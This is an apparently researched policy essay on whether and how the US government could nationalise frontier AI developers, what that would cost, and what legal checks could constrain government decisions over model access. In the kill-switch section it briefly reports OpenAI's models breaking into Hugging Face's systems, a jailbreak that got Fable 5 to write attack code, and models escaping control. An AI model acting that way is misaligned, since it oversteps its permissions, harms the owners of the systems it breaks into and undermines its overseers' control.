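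The danger at home is that everyone would need the government's permission to use a frontier model. A newspaper that Anthropic refused to serve today could go to OpenAI or Google. If Heron belonged to the only national project, the newspaper would have no American alternative of similar quality, and the officials who refused it might be the ones it was investigating. R Street reports a warning from Greg Lukianoff, who heads the free-speech group FIRE, that a government monopoly on advanced AI could also distort the production of knowledge. Users can at least compare answers when there are several independent models.

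Ackerman would reply that a handful of unelected owners already hold this power. Private concentration is a real problem, and a company with the only strong model could pressure a government as well as its customers. But a private monopolist cannot prosecute its critics or command an army. Nationalisation would leave rival companies in place if the state took over only one of them, but not if it merged them all.

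No government has had a monopoly on frontier AI, so there is no direct evidence of how one would behave. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows why it matters for an AI company to have other customers. While Anthropic fought its exclusion from military systems, it could still sell to banks, hospitals and software firms, and it had the money and independence to sue. A contractor inside a single national project would have only the government as a customer. An allied project might be safer, because a president who wanted to misuse Heron would face other governments with votes and, if the agreement provided for it, their own copies of the weights.

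## What would nationalising an AI company take?

A president would need a law from Congress and a great deal of money to nationalise an AI company. Even then, the government might not keep the people and computing power that produced the company's models.

### Authority and compensation

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take control of most American steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* that Truman had acted unlawfully. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had rejected a similar power when it passed a labour law in 1947.

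Judges now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in that case. Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress is opposed. The Defense Production Act gives a president some power over AI companies' contracts and supplies. The original act also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953. A court could treat the lapse much as the Supreme Court treated the 1947 vote, as a sign that Congress did not want presidents to have this power.

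Congress could pass a new law, but it has shown little sign of doing so. The Cairo Review reports that a draft bill on superintelligence by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures", and describes this as contingency planning. It lists four developments that could increase support for nationalisation in Washington: a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, a major training run that officials discover too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

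The law would also have to provide for payment, because the Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Courts normally set this at market value, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Ackerman's plan to give the owners nothing would therefore fail unless the companies were already worthless.

The government would probably owe compensation even if it took only a copy of the weights. In 1984, in a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment can protect trade secrets. Taking over a company temporarily could be expensive too. The army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, and the court later ruled that the government owed the owner for lost customers as well as rent. But payment can follow the takeover if the owners have a reliable way to claim it, so officials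 could seize a developer in a crisis and argue about the price for years.

### The price of two companies

Anthropic's market value is easy to observe because its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 19. They closed that day at $97.17, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). In early December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gave a closing price of $119.68.

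OpenAI is not yet publicly listed. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a funding round that was expected to value the company at $1.25 trillion. According to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026), the round was still open on December 1, and OpenAI had lowered its target from at least $1.4 trillion after disappointing investor interest.

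For comparison, the federal government spent $6.8 trillion in the first 11 months of the 2026 fiscal year, according to official estimates reported in The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early December | $1.75 trillion × 119.68 ÷ 97.17 | About $2.16 trillion |
| OpenAI, target valuation | – | $1.25 trillion |
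| Both companies | 2.16 + 1.25 | $3.41 trillion |
| Federal spending per month | $6.8 trillion ÷ 11 | About $0.62 trillion |
| Price in months of federal spending | 3.41 ÷ 0.62 | About 5.5 months |

Buying the two companies would therefore cost nearly half of what the federal government spends in a year. The government would almost certainly have to borrow the money, because it already ran a deficit of $1.99 trillion in fiscal 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). At an assumed interest rate of 4 per cent, borrowing another $3.41 trillion would cost about $136 billion a year. The government would own two valuable companies in return, so the purchase would not be a pure loss unless their value collapsed.

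The choice of valuation date could greatly change how much the government would have to pay. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the $83 a share that investors paid in the initial offering, and about $660 billion more two weeks later. A takeover bill would also move the share price while Congress debated it. Courts generally try to ignore changes in value caused by the government's own plans, but this would be difficult with a company whose prospects depend so much on what officials let it sell.

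The new owner would also inherit the company's spending commitments. Singh reports in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* that Anthropic has promised to spend nearly $901 billion on infrastructure, and Deutscher cites a July report that put OpenAI's chip and data centre commitments at more than $665 billion. Together these come to about $1.57 trillion. This sum should not be added to the purchase price, because investors already took the commitments into account when they valued the shares. But investors also expected both companies to keep selling their models widely. OpenAI's net revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of September. If a state owner reserved the best models for the military and a few banks, much of that revenue would disappear and taxpayers would have to cover the difference.

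### What the government would get

Buying shares on the stock exchange would not give the government control of Anthropic. The 980 million shares in the initial offering were about 5 per cent of the company, and Singh notes that the offering left public investors without control. A takeover law would have to transfer the controlling shares or the company's assets to the government.

The weights would be the easiest asset to take, since an official could leave with a copy. But they would lose value quickly if nobody improved the model, because anyone might be able to download a comparable open-weight model within months.

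The government would need the people who could build the next model, and it could not force them to stay. The Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour, and California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Buying the company would make leaving easier, because employees who owned shares would be paid for them. Few of them would then need a civil-service job, which usually pays less than $200,000 a year. The government could offer higher salaries by hiring a contractor to run the company, as it does with its nuclear weapons laboratories.

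Many of the researchers are also foreign nationals, and classified work normally requires a security clearance that only citizens can get. Anthropic had a similar problem in June, when the export directive cut its foreign engineers off from its newest models. Officials can make exceptions if they want someone's skills badly enough. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when his team started the first nuclear reactor for the American bomb programme in December 1942.

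Computing power is harder still to take over, because much of it belongs to other companies. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) describes Anthropic's infrastructure commitments as deals with partners, and lists Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among its investors. A government that took over Anthropic would acquire contracts to use data centres, but not the data centres themselves. It would then depend on Google, which is both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor. The Cairo Review predicts that cloud companies will join developers and governments in decisions about releasing models.

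Google's models would be the hardest to nationalise. Google DeepMind has no separate share price, and it uses the same chips, data and engineers as the search engine and the cloud business. Congress could buy all of Alphabet, Google's parent company, or try to separate a unit that was never meant to operate alone. xAI poses the same difficulty because it now belongs to SpaceX, a rocket company that ABC News valued at about $1.95 trillion. Combining all the leading developers would therefore cost far more than $3.41 trillion, or require Congress to break up several of the country's largest companies.

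### One project without a purchase

The government might be able to create a single national project without buying any AI companies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as an open research question how such a project would absorb the other developers. One possible answer, from a footnote in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), is that the president could use the Defense Production Act to take over the supply of computing power.

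Suppose American data centres contain five clusters large enough to train a frontier model, and Heron's developer and its competitors rent all of them. The president orders the clusters' owners to serve a federal project first, and the project reserves all of their capacity. The developers keep their weights, staff and shareholders, and can still sell their existing models, because running a model takes less computing power in one place than training one. But they cannot train better models in the United States. As their existing models fall behind, researchers who want to work at the frontier have to join the project.

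This would be much cheaper than a takeover. Buying five clusters of 500,000 chips each outright would cost $75 billion to $125 billion, based on Woodward and Rogoyski's figure of $3 billion to $5 billion per 100,000 chips. That is 2 to 4 per cent of the price of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The developers might not be entitled to compensation either. During the First World War the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output of steel plate for a year. Omnia, a firm with a valuable contract to buy some of that steel, asked for compensation. The Supreme Court refused in 1923 because the government had taken the steel and not the contract. A court could refuse compensation to a developer that lost its rented cluster for the same reason.

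Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the Act appears to allow this, but that it is disputed whether it would be feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Developers could also train models abroad if they found enough chips there and officials let them move the weights. A president who wanted to act quickly might still prefer this route, because it could begin with an order instead of a vote and a $3.41 trillion budget request.

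### Three earlier takeovers

The American railways are a precedent for government control without ownership. In 1916 Congress authorised the president to take over transport systems in wartime, and Woodrow Wilson did so in December 1917, when freight cars were jamming the lines to the eastern ports. The owners kept their companies and received a yearly rent equal to their average operating income over the three years to June 1917. Federal managers pooled equipment and cut duplicate services, which eased the congestion. But wages and other costs rose faster than fares and freight rates, and the Treasury lost roughly a billion dollars before the government returned the railways to their owners in March 1920.

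Renting an AI developer would avoid the purchase price, but the railway formula, which averaged income over three past years, would not work. Railways had fairly steady incomes, whereas Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than twelve times what it had been a year earlier. A three-year average would reflect a far smaller business, and Anthropic's owners would surely go to court.

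Supporters of a national AI project more often think of the atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the army's programme to a civilian commission and made the federal government the sole owner of fissile material and of nearly all the plants that produced it. Anyone whose materials or patents the government took could claim just compensation. Compensation cost little because the government had already paid for almost everything. The commission hired companies such as General Electric to run the plants.

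The US government's monopoly on atomic energy, established in 1946, was strict but did not last. Its secrecy rules shut out Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and Britain followed in 1952. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors under licence. Taking over AI now would be much more disruptive, because businesses throughout the economy already depend on frontier models, whereas there was hardly any private atomic industry in 1946.

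Schneier and Nathan Sanders want the government to step in only if the developers collapse, and Britain did something similar with the mortgage lender Northern Rock. Savers queued outside its branches in September 2007, and the bank survived on emergency loans from the Bank of England. In February 2008 Parliament passed a nationalisation law within days, and the government took all the shares. The owners got nothing, because the law required an independent valuer to assume that the bank had no public support, and without that support the shares were worthless. The government later split the bank, kept most of the old mortgages and sold the branches and savings accounts to Virgin Money.

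Waiting for a failure could therefore reduce the price from trillions of dollars to almost nothing. However, Northern Rock still had income while officials reorganised it, because borrowers kept repaying their mortgages. An AI developer might not, because a model earns money only while it is good enough to attract customers, and a failing developer's best researchers would probably leave before the government took over. There is also no sign of a collapse in Anthropic's share price, although OpenAI's lower target shows that investors' patience is limited.

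### Safeguards for a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AI development, but proposes seven safeguards in case it does. The most important is a board of civilian technical experts. Congress would give it the power to approve or block the largest training runs and risky uses of a new model within the project. Before each main stage, the engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptably low. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

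A second safeguard is a set of rules for emergency pauses. Any member of the technical staff who saw signs of imminent danger could stop a training run. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would have the final say on when to resume. The president could also order a halt.

Most of the remaining proposals are meant to get accurate information to the people in charge. Engineers would report test results on a fixed schedule and have protected ways to dissent. Auditors would check whether the project followed its own rules, and a separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe. An intelligence unit would track China's progress and plan for crises. It would be independent of the people building the model, who might otherwise exaggerate the Chinese threat to justify moving faster. A national laboratory would develop ways to verify an international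 agreement to limit AI.

The last safeguard limits how far the project could use AI to speed up its own research. If AI made the work 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it.

The US government could supply some of this quite easily. It has run a system for urgent intelligence warnings since 1959. In its first year, the system cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

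An independent board would be much harder to guarantee. The nearest precedent is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose decisions bind the companies that run reactors. President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025. That January, he had removed about 17 inspectors general, who audit government departments. Congress could pass a law protecting board members from dismissal, but the Supreme Court has sided with presidents in several recent disputes over their power to dismiss such officials. A board member who halted the country's only frontier project would also face far more pressure than a reactor regulator does.

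Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so a project that obeyed these rules would probably have to pause. A government that had just spent trillions of dollars to stay ahead of China would find a pause very hard to accept.

Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favour an international halt, rate a US national project as low-risk for misuse but high-risk for war, lasting authoritarian rule and loss of control over AI. These ratings are judgements, but they are plausible because the safeguards against the last two risks depend on a president accepting limits on a project he controls.

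### Which companies could use the model?

Neither the purchase nor the safeguards would determine who may use a nationalised model. Hastings-Woodhouse deliberately limits the board to technical safety and leaves decisions about the model's strategic use to other officials. The board could therefore rule that Heron was safe to run without deciding whether a community bank could use it.

Past takeovers do not settle who would get access to a nationalised model. The railways still carried the public's freight under federal control, although war supplies had priority. The 1946 Act, by contrast, kept atomic technology even from a close ally. The government could follow either example with a state-owned Heron. Selling it to every company would help pay for the data centres but would give more attackers a chance to get past its safeguards. If officials restricted it, they would have to choose between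 the large bank, the twelve-person software firm and the German hospital, just as its private developer did. Whoever ran the project would make that choice unless Congress wrote rules for it into the takeover law.

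## What rules would limit the abuse of access decisions?

A government can abuse its control over who uses a model without owning the model. In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary forced two privately owned models off the market without stating a factual reason, and officials still help choose early users by unpublished criteria. If the government will sometimes delay a model or pick its first users, Congress can at least decide in advance what procedures officials must follow.

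### Six checks on one decision

Suppose officials want to hold back the imagined model Heron for 60 days and let 40 companies use it in the meantime. If they published their criteria, a refused company could see what it had failed to show. Requiring written reasons at the time of each decision would stop officials from inventing better ones after somebody sued. If they disclosed the recipients, a refused bank could check whether a similar bank got in. Without the criteria, though, nobody could tell from the list whether those companies deserved early access.

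A deadline settles whether silence from officials counts as approval or refusal. American drug law has tried both. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative later found to cause severe birth defects. The FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly restarted the 60-day period by asking for more evidence. Since Congress changed the law in 1962, companies have had to wait for approval. Automatic release protects a developer from endless delay, but an overworked reviewer may let something dangerous through. A reviewer can also extend a deadline, for good or bad reasons, by calling an application incomplete.

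The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of staffing in discussing a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office. If developers may release a model when CAISI runs out of time, the rule works only if CAISI has the capacity to finish its reviews. If five developers each submitted four models a year and every review took 30 days, CAISI would have about 1.6 reviews under way on average (20 × 30 ÷ 365). But launches come in clusters, as they did in June, so the peak workload would be higher.

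The outcome of a court appeal depends heavily on which side has the burden of proof. If Heron's developer must prove that the model is safe, it will lose whenever the evidence is unclear, whereas unclear evidence favours release if officials must prove that the model is dangerous.

Letting Congress override access decisions would be a limited check. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a new law, which the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. Making restrictions expire unless Congress voted to extend them would be a stronger check, because the president would need Congress's support to keep them.

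### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed pending bill is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a risk that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to contribute by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Criticism of the president by Heron's developer would not be a lawful reason to use this power on the model.

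| Step | What the Secretary must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before a provisional order | Give notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there is no time | None |
| Provisional order | State a preliminary basis, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them | 45 days |
| Final order | Make a written finding with facts and reasons | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
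| The developer asks for an end to the order | Agree or refuse in writing | 14 days |

Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes how a developer could appeal an order. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, then go to the federal district court in Washington and on to the D.C. Circuit. Congress would receive every order. A developer that disobeyed an order could face fines of up to $10 million a day.

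These limits are much tighter than anything that applied in June, but they have gaps. The Secretary could renew a final order any number of times. Even without a renewal, the two orders could last 135 days, about as long as the best open-weight models recently took to catch up on cyber tasks. The Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment before making a finding, but only if the department had published methods for one, so a Secretary who wanted more discretion would have a reason not to publish any. An order could also apply to particular people or groups, so officials could choose who keeps access. Trahan's summary includes no criteria for that choice.

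The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation responded to the bill with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and other bills

On July 23 Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran announced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Homeland Security Secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

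The "kill switch" bill followed OpenAI's admission that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the bill covers a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. That definition may be broad enough to include jailbreaks. Anthropic did not intend Fable 5 to write attack code for a user who got past its safeguards, so an official could try to treat that as a loss of control.

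Neither bill appears to have had a vote, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The Senate has made no more progress. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would set up a framework for testing models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for votes on three further proposals. One of them, from Bernie Sanders, would permanently ban superintelligence, so the question of who may use it would not arise.

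### Five other approaches

| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | For how long | What appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for American Progress | The executive branch, under a new law | Congress would set the standard | Temporarily, with no stated limit | Courts, and possibly Congress |
| Federation of American Scientists | Federal agencies | An independent research centre's assessment; published criteria for partners | Up to 30 days of government testing, as now | Neither change creates one |
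| Dario Amodei | The government, after outside testing | Tests for four kinds of risk | 60 to 90 days before a model helps build the next | Unspecified protection against favouritism |
| Company-based regulation | A supervisor of large developers | The company's procedures and activities | Continuously | Depends on the law |
| Medicine-style approval | A specialist agency | The developer's proof of safety | Until the agency approves | A written refusal, then the courts |

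The Center for American Progress would apply its safeguards to any restriction, whatever law officials used to impose it. That would stop officials from avoiding the safeguards by using a different statute.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts Executive Order 14409's basic design but objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres take no money from developers, but several depend on the Defense Department, which spent much of 2026 in court against Anthropic. They would therefore be more independent of industry than of the government. The federation also wants the standards agency NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners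 based on what each organisation does.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on models that improve their successors, and control over the pace of the frontier. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would also let the government block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had limited the power to block releases to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It also called for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

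Amodei's proposed wait is unusual because it restricts developers' internal use, which equal-access rules don't restrict. If Heron went on sale during the wait, customers could use it for research before the developer used it to build a better model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has adopted a trial version of the wait that lasts only 14 days.

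Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large developers instead of individual models. A company might come under the rules once its yearly spending on AI research passed a set amount. Supervisors would look at how it guards secrets, tests its systems and prevents sabotage by insiders, much as financial regulators supervise banks. Because supervision would be continuous, officials would have fewer chances to favour or punish a company just before a launch. They would still need a separate power over individual models for emergencies.

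An approval system like the one for medicines puts the burden of proof on the developer. The bill closest to this, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

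The FDA generally does not decide which hospitals get an approved drug first, and it has a published process for doctors to request unapproved drugs for seriously ill patients. Both practices would be useful for AI, but the FDA's timescale would be too long. Amodei notes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, whereas a frontier model may have open-weight rivals within months. Developers can also change a model's safeguards every week, while a drug stays the same after its trials. Amodei compares AI to drugs, cars and aircraft, but prefers to copy the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

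### Gaming the thresholds

A developer that knows a threshold can try to stay just below it. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose Heron's main training took 0.80 × 10²⁶ operations, later reinforcement learning took 0.15 × 10²⁶, and another model used 0.10 × 10²⁶ to write practice material for Heron. The bill's definition expressly counts the first two amounts, which total 0.95 × 10²⁶, but does not mention the third. Whether the law covers Heron would depend on whether the third amount counts, because including it would bring the total to 1.05 × 10²⁶.

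Computing thresholds can also miss capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a California bill. Spending is harder to disguise, though a company could move it to a subsidiary. The FRONTIER Act uses both computing and spending, and counts affiliates' spending. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

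The risk of helping attackers is a reason to keep the test questions secret, but not the criteria for trusted partners. Publishing a rule that a trusted partner must run a water system serving at least 100,000 people, for example, would reveal nothing about Heron.

### Slow courts

A right of appeal is of little use to a developer if the restriction ends before a judge can rule. Anthropic's lawsuits over its exclusion from military work took months, whereas the June export controls were over in weeks. Expiry dates are more useful in such cases because the restriction ends without a judge unless the official acts to keep it in place. A written explanation from the official also makes it easier for a judge to decide on a request for temporary relief.

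### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were not well received outside Anthropic.

The charge has some merit. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would be little burden to it, but might be a large one for its rivals. The expense of audits would also be harder to bear for any small developer the law covered.

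Other parts of the plan would hurt Anthropic. The wait of 60 to 90 days is more than four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted, and Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The wait would hurt the leader most, because followers could keep building with older models. A company trying to shape the rules in its own favour would also normally want a weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can mostly exceed, whereas the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports.

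Large developers can also shape rules that are made without legislation, as they did with the White House's private framework. Public hearings and published drafts would at least let competitors see what those developers had asked for.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system. Strict European liability rules take effect on December 9, 2026. One advantage of liability is that, without approvals, there is no list of favoured customers. But it mainly works after the harm. If a criminal destroyed a hospital's records, the hospital would have to show that Heron made the attack possible, and no developer could compensate everyone after a large enough disaster. Liability would also leave the president's export-control powers unchanged. Londono (2026) argues in *We’re Setting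 Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that limits on the government's power to penalise AI companies are just as urgent as limits on the companies.

### The June directive under these rules

If the FRONTIER Act had been law on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have had to decide whether the Amazon jailbreak threatened a disaster as large as the bill requires. Anthropic could have replied that the bill covers only help that is "not publicly available", and that weaker models on the market could write the same attack code. Lutnick could have cited another clause that exempts public information only if it is available from a source other than an AI model. He might also have argued that a broader jailbreak would expose everything Mythos 5 could do, but he would have had to explain why that danger was imminent.

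Anthropic would have received either a chance to fix the problem before the restriction took effect or a written explanation of why there was no time. The order would also have had to describe the risk and the conditions for lifting the restriction, so Anthropic would have known on the first day what its new filter had to achieve.

The restriction could have been much narrower. The bill lets the Secretary define an order by the safeguards a model lacks. Lutnick could have told Anthropic to send security requests to an older model until the new filter was ready. Customers everywhere could then have kept using Fable 5 for other work, and Anthropic would not have needed to check anyone's nationality.

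The time limits would have changed less. A provisional order served on June 12 could have lasted until July 27, but Lutnick lifted the actual restriction on June 30. If Anthropic had applied to end the order on Monday, June 15, Lutnick would have had to answer by June 29 and could have refused. A court would probably not have finished the case by then. Congress would have received the order itself, whereas House members had to write to the department for an explanation.

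Under Amodei's June proposal, Lutnick would also have needed an outside assessment. That could have been a serious obstacle, because Anthropic says the department's own testers considered the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. The Federation of American Scientists' criteria would have helped most on June 26, when Lutnick approved a list of organisations for Mythos 5. A utility not on the list could have compared itself with those that were, if the criteria applied to lists made under export law.

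Lutnick might have avoided the FRONTIER Act altogether by saying that he was acting on different grounds. According to Trahan's summary, the act is the only means of restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick's letter relied partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence. The Center for American Progress's plan would close this gap because its safeguards would apply whatever law officials used.

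An act that governs only formal orders would not have changed OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6, because officials requested it without issuing an order. Congress could cover requests too by requiring officials to put each one in writing, with a reason and an end date, and send Congress a copy. OpenAI could still have agreed to wait, but its customers would have known why they were waiting and for how long.
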